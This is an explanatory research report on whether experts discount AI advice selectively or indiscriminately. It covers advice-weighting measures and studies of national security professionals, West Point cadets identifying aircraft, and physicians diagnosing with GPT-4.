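# Expert Discounting of AI and Algorithmic Advice: Selective or Indiscriminate?

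## How to tell selective from indiscriminate resistance

Experts in many fields now get advice from machines when they make decisions. A radiologist reads a chest X-ray next to a program's reading of the same image, a judge deciding on bail sees a statistical risk score, and an intelligence analyst may have a model's forecast to compare with their own. These experts can usually adopt the advice, move part of the way toward it or ignore it, and researchers have often found that professionals move less than lay people do.

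Discounting algorithmic advice seems to make experts less accurate, because even simple statistical rules have a good record against human judgment. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites Paul Meehl's 1954 review of 20 forecasting studies, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters, and a later meta-analysis of 136 studies on health and behaviour, in which algorithms had an average advantage of 10%. It also cites a 1986 study in which people with more knowledge of the domain relied less on an algorithm and did worse as a result.

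A machine that does better on average is still wrong in many individual cases, and an expert is the person most likely to notice. Reluctance to follow its advice can therefore be a virtue or a fault. In *selective resistance*, the expert rejects the advice more often when it is wrong than when it is right. In *indiscriminate discounting*, the expert gives the advice little weight either way. It is hard to tell these two apart by counting only how often the expert follows the machine. In *uncritical acceptance*, the expert usually follows the advice, but as with indiscriminate discounting, the response doesn't depend on whether the advice is right.

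### First judgment, advice, final judgment

Long before AI systems gave advice, psychologists had a standard method for studying it, called the judge-advisor system. A participant (the "judge") records a first judgment, receives advice and then gives a final judgment. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) used this method to ask undergraduates for the dates of historical events. In a sample item, a participant who answered that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 sees that an adviser labelled K answered 1830, and may then revise.

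For numerical answers like these, *weight on advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the person travels:

weight on advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

Suppose the participant settles on 1890. That is a move of 15 years out of a possible 75, so the weight is 0.2, where 0 means no change and 1 means full adoption. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have given the correct year on this item.

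The average weight on advice in such experiments is low, usually 0.2 to 0.3 according to Himmelstein and Budescu (2022). Yaniv's 30 students averaged 0.27, although their advisers were fellow students who were slightly more accurate, with an average error of 50 years against 56. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this tendency to mark down other people's opinions relative to one's own *egocentric discounting*. They also found that advisers acquire a reputation quickly and lose a good one more easily than they gain it. Yaniv's explanation for the discounting is that people can recall the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's, so their own answer seems better supported. These findings all concern human advisers, and a professional who gives an AI's advice a weight of 0.25 is discounting it roughly as much as students discount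 advice from other students.

*Algorithm aversion* is the narrower tendency to prefer human judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. In the first of five studies, Dietvorst and colleagues had 361 participants act as MBA admissions officers. Some watched a statistical model forecast how well 15 past applicants had done, some made forecasts themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. Each participant then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. Across the five studies, people who had seen the model's performance were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

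That design cannot distinguish selective from indiscriminate resistance, because participants picked one forecaster for all ten bonus rounds and so could not accept the model's good forecasts and refuse its bad ones. They were also lab volunteers and online workers, not professionals in the field.

### When a low weight is the right weight

An expert who barely moves may simply know more than the adviser. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out how far a person ought to move under simple assumptions. Suppose both estimates scatter around the truth without bias, and the two errors are independent. Measure each party's inaccuracy by its error variance, the average squared error. With a weight w on the advice, the final estimate has an error variance of

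(1 − w)² × own variance + w² × adviser's variance

and the weight that makes this as small as possible is

best weight on advice = own variance ÷ (own variance + adviser's variance)

If an adviser's error variance is 4, a lay person whose own variance is also 4 should give the advice a weight of 0.5, which reduces the variance of the final estimate to 2. An expert with a variance of 1 should give it a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, which reduces the variance to 0.8. If the expert used the lay person's weight of 0.5, the variance would rise to 1.25, so the expert would have done better without the advice. Experts in an experiment can therefore give advice less than half the weight that lay people give it even when both groups weight it optimally.

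The same low weight is a mistake when the AI is more accurate than the expert. Suppose the AI has a variance of 1 and the expert has a variance of 4. The best weight on the AI is now 0.8, which gives a combined variance of 0.8. An expert who stays at a weight of 0.2 gets a variance of 2.6. The expert behaves the same way in both examples, and only the relative accuracy has changed. A low weight therefore means little without measurements of both the AI's *standalone accuracy* (how well it does on the same cases with no human involved) and the expert's unaided accuracy.

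A superior expert loses less accuracy from overconfidence than one might expect. If the expert with a variance of 1 believes their advantage over the adviser is three times its actual size, Bednarik and Schultze's formulas give a weight on the advice of about 0.08 and a final variance of 0.88, compared with the attainable 0.80. Their result also implies that the best weight is never zero, as long as both parties' error variances are finite and above zero.

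That last result depends heavily on the errors being independent, though. Experts and machines may learn from the same material and make mistakes on the same cases. If the errors of the expert and the adviser correlate at 0.5, with the variances still at 1 and 4, the best weight for the expert to give the advice drops to zero. *Private information*, meaning relevant facts that the human has and the machine lacks, is another reason to discount advice, but only in particular cases.

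Yaniv's students did underweight advice by this kind of standard. Yaniv used the true dates to estimate that the best average weight on advice was 0.44, well above the 0.27 they actually used. The more knowledgeable half of the group gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less knowledgeable half 0.33, so Yaniv concluded that people did not discount "indiscriminately". Yaniv used that word in a different sense from this report's. People who knew less relied more on advice, but this does not show that anyone could tell good advice from bad.

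Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to answering that question. Yaniv generated advice for 76 participants by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years from their own answers, so that half the advice pointed toward the truth and half away from it. Averaged over the three distances Yaniv used, the more knowledgeable participants gave helpful advice a weight of 0.31 and unhelpful advice 0.23, while the less knowledgeable gave them 0.37 and 0.32. The difference between helpful and unhelpful advice was statistically significant, but it shows only weak selectivity, because the knowledgeable participants discounted both kinds and discounted unhelpful advice only slightly more.

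Averages can also hide selective use of advice. Himmelstein and Budescu model each response as one of three moves: decline the advice, adopt it, or compromise. A mean weight of 0.25 could come from an expert who moves a quarter of the way toward the advice every time, or from one who adopts it in full in one case in four and declines it in the rest. If those are the cases where the advice is better, the second expert is using it very well. Individual weights varied widely in Yaniv's first experiment, where 58% were 0.3 or below and 22% were 0.7 or above.

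### Helpful and harmful switches

Experiments on numerical forecasts, such as one with national security professionals, measure the weight people give advice by how far they move toward it. People can't move partway from "benign" to "malignant", so for a diagnosis or a verdict, researchers count changes of mind instead. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) sets out a way to do this that other researchers have since adopted. It records the person's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final judgment, and considers only cases where the first judgment differs from the advice. When the two agree from the start, the final judgment doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

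Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the *helpful switch rate* is the share in which the person ends up right. Schemmer and colleagues call this relative AI reliance (RAIR). Among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the *harmful switch rate* is the share in which the person ends up wrong. For these cases, Schemmer and colleagues report relative self-reliance (RSR), the share in which the person keeps the right answer, so the harmful switch rate is 1 − RSR.

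If experts resist advice selectively, the helpful rate is clearly higher than the harmful rate. If they discount advice indiscriminately, both rates are low and about equal. If they accept it uncritically, both are high.

For example, an expert working alone might get 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and an AI working alone might get 80 right, with independent errors.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
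| Expert right at first | 56 | 14 |
| Expert wrong at first | 24 | 6 |

Expert and AI disagree on 38 cases. A switch helps on 24 of them and hurts on 14. Write a for the helpful switch rate and b for the harmful one, and assume the expert leaves an answer alone when the AI agrees with it. The number of correct final answers is then

70 + 24a − 14b

| Expert's behaviour | a | b | Correct out of 100 |
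|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate discounting | 0.1 | 0.1 | 71 |
| Uncritical acceptance | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Selective resistance | 0.6 | 0.1 | 83 |

When a and b are equal, the formula reduces to 70 + 10a, which is at most 80. An expert who switches at the same rate on right and wrong advice therefore can't beat the AI alone, whatever that rate is. Some selectivity is necessary to beat the AI, but it may not be enough. An expert who never makes a harmful switch but makes only 30% of the helpful ones gets about 77 right, fewer than the AI gets alone.

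Indiscriminate acceptance or refusal can be rational. In the example, an expert who cannot tell when the AI is wrong does best by switching every time and getting the 80. Schemmer and colleagues similarly argue that when an AI's errors follow no pattern a human could detect, people should always follow the AI if it is better than they are on average and never follow it if it is worse.

Cruder measures than these two rates are common, but they don't distinguish selective from indiscriminate switching. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the "switch fraction" as the share of initial disagreements in which the user moves to the system's answer. The selective expert in the table switches in about 42% of disagreements. An expert who switched in 42% of disagreements at random would have the same switch fraction but would get 74 cases right instead of 83. Simple agreement with the AI is an even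 worse measure, because an expert who never changes an answer still agrees with it on 62 cases out of 100. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI is right on 7 cases out of 10 and a person follows 7 of its 10 recommendations. The person's score can be as low as 4 or as high as 10, depending on which 7 they follow.

Schemmer and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how easily one rate can mislead without the other. They recruited 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. In the group that received bare advice, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. An RSR of 71.9% means that participants who were initially right switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, close to the 29.6% rate of helpful switches, with a margin of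 about 3 points on each. Participants therefore changed their answer a little over a quarter of the time when the AI disagreed, whether or not it was right, and their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. This makes it hard to accept Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation of the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

Another group saw the same advice, plus highlights on the words in the review that had most influenced the AI. Their helpful rate was 38.9% and their harmful rate 30.6%, and accuracy rose by about 2.5 points. So this group was modestly selective, on a task where unaided participants did little better than chance.

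Some researchers use signal detection theory for the same purpose, because it separates how readily people accept advice from how well they tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. The usual measure of discrimination, d′, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate after each is converted to a standard normal score, so it is zero when the rates are equal. Schemmer and colleagues' averages give a d′ of about 0.04 without the highlighted words and 0.23 with them. The selective expert in the 100-case example has a d′ of about 1.5.

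The separation is useful because a stubborn expert may still be able to tell good advice from bad. With a helpful rate of 10% and a harmful rate of 2%, an expert almost never follows the machine, yet d′ is close to 0.8. That expert is unwilling to follow advice, so the remedy would presumably differ from the one for an expert who can't tell good advice from bad at all.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar division in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, in response to conflicting evidence. Human-AI teams often do better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little. In some of the same experiments, however, most of the lost accuracy came from people accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that they rely on it too much. The researchers split the shortfall from the best attainable score into a loss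 from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from following it on the wrong cases. They measure both losses in payoffs, so picking the wrong side adds little to the loss when the human and AI were about equally likely to be right.

The expert in the table who scores 71 switches on roughly 4 cases in 100. Even if every switch had helped, the score would have been only about 74, so most of the shortfall comes from switching too seldom. When experts switch this rarely, final accuracy barely reflects whether they can tell good advice from bad, and a researcher has to look at the two rates themselves. Guo and colleagues also set the standard for a successful combination at the accuracy of the better party alone. That is 80 in the 100-case example, so an expert who improves from 70 to 75 does not meet it.

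### What a study has to contain

A study can distinguish selective from indiscriminate resistance only if it gives experts both right and wrong advice. If the advice is always right, the study can measure only helpful switches, and if it is always wrong, only harmful ones. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) points out that a person who refuses all advice looks resilient when the advice is bad but loses the benefit when it is good. In Liu's reanalysis of data on art judgments, the participants who held up best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right. Some studies, including ones with dermatologists, have given the same professionals both kinds of advice.

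Wrong advice becomes rarer as AI systems improve. If an expert is right on 90% of cases and the AI on 95%, and their errors are independent, a harmful switch is possible in fewer than 5 cases in 100. Researchers therefore oversample the AI's errors. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was 86% accurate overall but 50% accurate on the reviews that participants saw. Oversampling makes the harmful switch rate measurable, but it also makes final accuracy in the experiment a poor guide to accuracy in practice. It is better to combine the two switch rates from the experiment with realistic numbers of right and wrong cases. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a more reliable machine, which is not always a safe assumption.

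Researchers also need to record the expert's first judgment, made before seeing the AI's advice. Without it, they can't tell whether a wrong final answer that matches the AI's wrong advice came from the advice or from the expert's own mistake. *Beyond AI advice* applies a partial substitute to data that lack first judgments. It compares the average decisions of a group that worked without AI and a group that had it, and expresses the difference as a share of the change that was possible. This method gives rates for cases and groups but cannot show what any one person did.

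Asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's recommendation may cause some of the resistance that an experiment measures. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on an answer they have already given, and that in many workplaces nobody forms an independent judgment before the AI's recommendation appears.

Comparable difficulty is probably the hardest condition for researchers to meet, since AI errors do not fall on cases at random. If the wrong advice falls on cases that experts find easy, they will reject it because they are sure of their own answers, and the harmful switch rate will be low even if they have no idea when the AI tends to fail. Liu's framework includes a measure that helps detect this problem, which is the person's accuracy before advice on the cases where the AI is wrong. If there is a large gap between that figure and first-judgment accuracy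 on the remaining cases, the two switch rates may not be comparable. A cleaner solution is to show the same case with right advice to some experts and with wrong advice to others.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 online participants to judge used-car prices with an AI that made one assessment from each car's photographs and another from its specifications. They controlled for accuracy by choosing cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. When the display revealed that the assessments agreed, participants followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Since agreement did not predict accuracy, their extra trust could not have been a reasonable response to better advice.

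Even with well-matched cases, a helpful switch rate above the harmful one does not prove that an expert can spot the AI's mistakes. The helpful rate comes from cases the person first got wrong, the harmful rate comes from cases the person first got right, and people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. An expert who ignores the quality of the advice and gives way whenever they feel unsure will therefore have a higher helpful rate. This still counts as selective resistance and raises accuracy, but it comes from knowing one's own limits and offers no protection when the expert is hesitant but right and the AI is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale along with their first judgment. Such ratings let researchers compare responses to right and wrong advice among people who were equally confident.

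## National security professionals given forecasting advice

National security professionals often estimate how likely an event is long before anyone can check the answer. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave the same advice to 70 of these professionals in the United States and 301 online participants. The professionals adjusted their estimates toward the advice less than the lay participants did, and they discounted it whether they believed it came from people or from an algorithm.

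This was the last in a series of experiments on the *source label*, meaning what researchers tell people about who or what produced the advice. In the earlier ones, lay participants gave the same numerical advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than from other people. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people when participants guessed how much a man weighed from a photograph, 0.37 and 0.21 when they forecast songs' chart positions, and 0.38 and 0.26 when they guessed about romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the romantic attraction result, and the researchers expected the opposite. In another experiment, 66% of participants chose to stake a bonus on a statistical model's estimate instead of their own.

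Lay people preferred algorithms but still gave their advice too little weight. Logg and colleagues told one group that their advice came from a single person and another that it came from an algorithm drawing on 314 people's estimates. On average, participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34. By the researchers' standard, the correct weights were 0.5 for a single person's guess and 1 for the 314-person average, so participants underweighted both, and the algorithm by more.

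### Four questions under two labels

A government employee recruited the professionals through email lists. Most were government employees and contractors. The professionals and the online participants answered four questions, received advice on each and then gave a final answer.

| Question | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the man in the photograph weigh? | 163 lb | 164 lb | not applicable |
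| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016? | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes (December 29, 2016) | 1.55 |
| Will the UK invoke Article 50, the formal step for leaving the EU, before July 1, 2017? | 54% | Yes (March 29, 2017) | 0.42 |

The three forecasts used as advice were averages from the Good Judgment Open, an online tournament in which thousands of people predict political events. Logg and colleagues told some participants that each number was the average estimate of the tournament's forecasters and told others that it was an algorithm's estimate. The researchers considered both descriptions true because averaging is a simple algorithm.

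Across the four questions, the professionals gave advice much less weight than lay participants did, a gap of 0.60 standard deviations. Lay participants again preferred the algorithm, while the professionals heavily discounted both sources. The evidence that the label affected the two groups differently is weaker (p = 0.025). Only 61 professionals answered all four questions, or about 30 per label if they split evenly.

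So the professionals' resistance was not specific to machines. It looks like a stronger form of egocentric discounting, since Logg and colleagues report that the professionals gave advice less than the 0.3 weight typical in advice research. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which attorneys gave advice on jury verdicts less weight than law students did. The professionals who saw the three forecasts labeled as human gave them little weight even though they knew each one was an average across many forecasters, not one person's opinion.

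### Did the discounting make their forecasts worse?

Logg and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from what happened. If p is the probability that someone gave an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, their version of the score is

Brier score = (p − o)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − o))² = 2(p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 2. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.5. The best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, the government-funded research programme that preceded the Open, averaged 0.25 in their first week.

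The professionals and the lay participants were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as human, but the lay participants were more accurate when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by discounting the algorithm.

That conclusion rests on only three forecasts, and the advice was poor on average, with a mean Brier score of 0.68, worse than answering 50% every time. Following it could still have helped people whose own forecasts were worse. Someone who gave the Tesla question 70% and moved halfway to the advice would have improved their score from 0.98 to about 0.41. If they gave the sanctions question 30% and moved halfway, their score would have worsened from 0.98 to about 1.25, a smaller change than the gain on Tesla.

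The quality of the advice also depended heavily on sanctions that came two days before the deadline. Without them, the same three forecasts would have had a mean score of 0.18, and following the advice would have looked like an excellent policy. The interaction between expertise and label in the accuracy results is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The photograph is the clearest case of good advice, as 163 pounds was almost exactly right, but it has little to do with national security.

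Selective professionals would have given the Tesla advice more weight than the sanctions advice. Logg and colleagues show the professionals' weight on each question only in a bar chart without printed values, and they report no test of whether the weights for Tesla and sanctions differed. They write of their participants in general that people "seemed largely insensitive to the quality of advice".

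Researchers could learn very little from even precise weights for those two questions. A professional might have moved further on Tesla because they knew less about car sales than about sanctions. The 12% forecast may not have been a mistake, since events that good forecasters give a 12% chance should happen about one time in eight. Some professionals may also have had private information about sanctions. Researchers would need many questions of each kind to distinguish selective resistance from luck and differences in subject.

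The professionals may have been too sure of themselves. Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. That is some reason to doubt that the professionals were right to give advice very little weight. But Friedman also found that the officials' biases are widespread among the general public, so overconfidence alone does not explain why the professionals in Logg and colleagues' study took less advice than lay people.

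The professionals were also older than the lay group, with an average age of 46 against 39, and all but three of the 70 were men, compared with about half of the lay group. They reported making forecasts at work more often, but averaged only 3.7 on a scale from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 ("multiple times a day"). Logg and colleagues did not choose them for a record of accurate forecasts. The experiment shows how these professionals responded to a bare number from an unfamiliar source, and they might respond differently to a system whose record they knew.

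### West Point cadets identifying aircraft

An experiment with future army officers is a better test of selective resistance because it used both right and wrong advice on a task with checkable answers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, the cadets had ten rounds with time limits of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden.

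In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. Kahn and colleagues labelled the recommendation as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. They randomised whether the recommendation was right. For comparison, they used data on 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an identical experiment across nine countries in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

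The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. Kahn and colleagues report two conflicting sets of figures, 6.5% against 11.6% in their main comparison and 14% against 23% in their summary statistics, but in both the cadets' rate is roughly 60% of the public's. As with Logg and colleagues' professionals, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst made little difference to the cadets, who switched in 6.5% of rounds with the AI and 6.1% with the human. The public's rates were 12.1% and 11.1%, and neither group's difference was significant.

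Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better calibrated trust. Relying more on well-tested advisers would be sensible with real equipment, but it could not have improved the cadets' accuracy here, because the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct independently of how the adviser was described.

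Kahn and colleagues limited their comparison of right and wrong advice to the AI's recommendations in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). They call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. About half the rounds in these totals had right advice, so the rates are higher when measured only on rounds with wrong advice. Using a statistical model that adjusts for practice accuracy, background in AI and other differences, they estimate these higher rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

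The figures for correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's, and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. But these percentages seem to include everyone who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch, so the 44.4% is not a rate of rejecting good advice. The design should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice for 236 cadets, which is close to the 516 in the analysis. An analysis of disagreements alone would have included far fewer rounds.

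The published counts allow a rough estimate of the two switch rates if we assume that half the advice was right and that participants' first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for the public).

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with right advice (assumed to be half) | 258 | 796 |
| Right advice, no switch (reported) | 229 | 718 |
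| Switches to right advice (estimated) | 29 | 78 |
| Switches to wrong advice (reported) | 20 | 143 |
| Helpful switch rate (estimated) | 49% | 20% |
| Harmful switch rate (estimated) | 10% | 35% |

On these estimates, the cadets resisted wrong advice selectively and the public did not. The rates are uncertain, particularly the cadets' helpful rate, which comes from only about 29 switches. Practice accuracy may also be a poor guide to the accuracy of first answers, since the practice rounds had no time limit or hidden features. If only 60% of the cadets' first answers were right, their rates would be about 28% and 13%, which is still selective. If 65% of the public's first answers were right, both of their rates would be about 28%, which is not selective.

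The cadets may have done well because they could check advice they doubted by comparing the visible features with the guide, whereas nobody could look up whether sanctions would follow a cyber attack. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, and more sceptical of AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while in the public sample agreement was more common.

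It is less clear that military training made the difference. The cadets were all at one American academy and took part in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries in 2022. The cadets were also more likely to be men and to study science or engineering. They were still students, so the result may not apply to experienced officers. In *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (Defense One, 2026), Horowitz said the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

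Serving personnel may be more reluctant to follow AI advice when the task is more realistic. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion. Extra caution is reasonable when a wrong recommendation could kill civilians, but reluctance alone does not show whether personnel could tell a sound recommendation from an unsound one.

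## Physicians diagnosing with GPT-4

Researchers prepared the advice given to the national security professionals and the West Point cadets, but a physician using a chatbot has to ask for advice, and its quality depends partly on what the physician types. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which physicians with access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored barely higher than physicians without it. GPT-4 on its own scored well above both groups. Some of the physicians may never have received good advice from GPT-4, which would weaken the common interpretation that physicians ignore good advice.

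### Six unpublished cases

Goh and colleagues recruited 50 physicians by email from three American academic medical centers (Stanford, the University of Virginia and Harvard's Beth Israel Deaconess). The group included 26 attending physicians and 24 residents, who were still in training. Most practised internal medicine, and the median time in practice was three years. The researchers randomly assigned half to use GPT-4 along with their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half to use only their usual resources. Nobody received training in how to write prompts, and physicians with GPT-4 could use it as much or as little as they liked.

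Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from a set of 105 based on real patients. Researchers had used them since the 1990s without releasing them, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes the one case that the researchers later published as an example. A 76-year-old man had severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walked. The pain began a few days after doctors used a balloon to widen a coronary artery. He also felt feverish and tired, and blood tests showed new anemia and a buildup of waste products that the kidneys normally clear. The correct diagnosis was cholesterol embolism, in which pieces of cholesterol break off from an artery wall and block smaller vessels.

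The physicians filled in a grid that Goh and colleagues adapted from *structured reflection*, a technique in which physicians spell out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. Two graders scored each case without knowing which group the answer came from.

| Part of the answer | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 6 |
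| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps, such as tests | 2 |

The total of 19 is inferred from the published scores. UVA School of Medicine's *Does Chat GPT Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?* (2024) gives the two groups' medians as 76.3% and 73.7%, which correspond to 14.5 and 14 points out of 19. It calls these figures "diagnostic accuracy", but the final diagnosis is worth only about a tenth of the score and the lists of findings nearly two-thirds, so a physician could name the right disease every time and still score badly.

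### A gain of half a point

The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of half a point on the rubric. Goh and colleagues estimated the gain at 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8) after accounting for differences between physicians and between cases. Results were similar in the subgroups.

| Physicians | Median with GPT-4 | Median without | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
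|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76% | 74% | 2 (−4 to 8) |
| Attendings | 79% | 75% | 0.5 (−9 to 1) |
| Residents | 76% | 74% | 3 (−6 to 11) |
| Used ChatGPT less than monthly | 76% | 76% | −0.5 (−8 to 7) |
| Used ChatGPT more than monthly | 79% | 74% | 5 (−7 to 16) |

The upper limit of 1 for attendings is probably a misprint for 10, since these intervals should be roughly symmetrical. Regular ChatGPT users seem to have gained the most, as one would expect if skill with chatbots mattered, but the interval is far too wide to be sure.

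The trial did not show that GPT-4 was useless to physicians. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* that the trial's confidence interval allows for some benefit and some harm. The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a difference of 8 points, so it could easily have missed smaller gains.

The result for the final diagnosis is more encouraging, though also uncertain. Graders rated each final diagnosis as incorrect, partly correct or most correct, and the GPT-4 group had 1.4 times the odds of a higher rating (interval 0.7 to 2.8). Goh and colleagues also compared incorrect diagnoses with those that were at least partly correct, and found an odds ratio of 1.9 (0.9 to 4.0). If 70% of diagnoses were at least partly correct without GPT-4, an odds ratio of 1.9 would raise that to about 82%. That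 increase would matter to patients, but it would barely change the total score, because the final diagnosis counts for 2 of the 19 points.

To test GPT-4 alone, the researchers refined a prompt over several attempts and submitted it with each full case and its questions. They ran each case three times in separate sessions and mixed GPT-4's answers with the physicians' for grading. GPT-4's median score was 92%, and its adjusted advantage over physicians without GPT-4 was 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30. Goh and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory. It is based on 18 answers to six cases, so GPT-4's true advantage on cases of this kind could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

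OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, did even better on the same cases. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) report a median score of 97%. They estimate that it scored 18.6 points higher than the physicians with GPT-4, but the number of cases was still small, and the interval ran from −2.0 to 39.3. They put its lead over GPT-4 alone at 4.4 points, which implies that GPT-4 alone was about 14 points ahead of the physicians who had access to it. Goh and colleagues' own estimates imply the same figure.

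GPT-4 alone had the researchers' refined prompt and the complete case, while the physicians who used it typed whatever they chose. The 92% measures what GPT-4 could do with good instructions, and the advice the physicians saw may have been worse. The trial therefore did not isolate the effect of adding a physician, although Andrew Parsons, one of its investigators, told UVA School of Medicine that doing so had "actually reduced diagnostic accuracy".

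### Rejected advice or poor questions

Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess who helped design the trial, expected GPT-4 to help the physicians. After seeing the results, he read their exchanges with it and concluded that they had often kept their diagnosis when GPT-4 contradicted it. He told the New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, that the physicians "didn't listen to AI" when it disagreed with them. Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error at Erasmus Medical Center and was not involved in the trial, said in the same article that this was unsurprising because people tend to be overconfident when they think they are right.

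Jonathan Chen, the trial's senior author, also read the exchanges and noticed that many physicians used GPT-4 like a search engine, asking narrow questions such as whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. According to Chen, only a fraction realised that they could paste in the whole case and ask for a full answer, so few saw how good GPT-4's answers could be. Under this *elicitation explanation*, the physicians never obtained the good advice, so they could not have rejected it.

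Both may be right about different physicians, but neither gave counts. The difference matters because training in prompts, which Goh and colleagues suggest, would help physicians who ask poor questions but do little for those who read a correct diagnosis and dismiss it. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2024) infers from the scores alone that many physicians disagreed with GPT-4's diagnosis or did not consider it, which assumes they had asked for one. Barone and colleagues also note that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.

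Chen also suggested to Stanford HAI that physicians who feel they have the diagnosis may not spend time writing out why. The rubric penalises that heavily, and the physicians had only an hour, in which they finished a median of five cases. GPT-4 fills in every box and is under no such time pressure. Some of the 14-point gap could therefore come from a difference in how much people and models write, and a physician who agreed with GPT-4 completely could still have scored well below it.

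In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a physician writing as allenlimd complains more broadly that rubrics reward exhaustive lists over focused answers. The critique nevertheless counts these six cases among the tests where AI's advantage was small or absent, because o1-preview's lead over physicians was not statistically significant. That is a weak reason, since the estimated lead was about 20 points and the interval was wide. The grid limits everyone to three diagnoses, which prevents the longest lists, but it still gives 12 of its 19 points for findings.

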